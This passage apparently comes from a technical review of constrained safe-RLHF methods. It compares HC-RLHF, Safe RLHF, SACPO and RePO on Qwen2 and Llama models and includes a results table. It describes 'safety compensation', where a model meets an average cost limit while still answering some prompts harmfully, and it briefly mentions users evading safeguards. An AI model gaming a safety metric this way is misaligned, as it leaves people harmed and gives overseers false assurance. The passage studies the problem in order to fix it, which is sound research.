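The guarantee covers the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if users change what they ask, for instance to evade safeguards. It also does not cover errors in the cost model. The limit of zero is itself doubtful, because they train the cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that made zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. A language model can therefore meet this limit without being harmless by any human standard.

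In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials provide no evidence that the test would reject an unsafe model. In single runs with Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits tried, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

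GPT-4, with no human judges, compared responses from the two methods' Llama3.2-3B models on 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF on 29, with 25 ties. If neither model were more likely to be preferred, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen. For helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30.

### When safe prompts offset harmful ones

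A model can meet a limit on average cost and still answer some prompts harmfully. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts, where one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is harmful.

The general objection to constraining expected cost is stronger here because a learned cost can be negative. In Safety Gym, a safe step has zero cost, so it can lower the average but cannot cancel the cost of a harmful step. With a learned cost, an emphatic refusal can have a negative cost that offsets the positive cost of a harmful answer elsewhere. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they constrained the average instead because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter rule.

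Peng and colleagues' RePO replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so a safe response earns no credit. In practice, it trains safe responses for reward alone and unsafe ones for a weighted combination of reward and lower cost. The penalty grows with the average of max(0, C), up to a cap, and never falls. The method doesn't rely on a zero duality gap, because strict feasibility probably fails under a limit on max(0, C).

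They first took a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two models. The cost model in the table is the one used in training.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
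|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost seven points below the limit, but the cost model rated nearly a quarter of the responses unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses on both language models, according to both judges.

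GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap comes from GPT-4 evaluating responses to a largely different set of prompts, and it already rated fewer responses as safe before training. But on Alpaca-7B, the cost model also rated Safe RLHF, which used PPO to minimise a learned cost, as the safer baseline, while GPT-4 rated SACPO as safer.

A limit on every response also requires a more accurate cost model. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average, but max(0, C) counts only the false alarms. Suppose every response is safe, but the cost model gives 14% of them a positive cost, and those costs average 2. The average of max(0, C) over all responses is then 0.28, so RePO's penalty keeps rising to its cap even though there is no harm to remove. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes an intermediate approach,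 RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average or each response separately.
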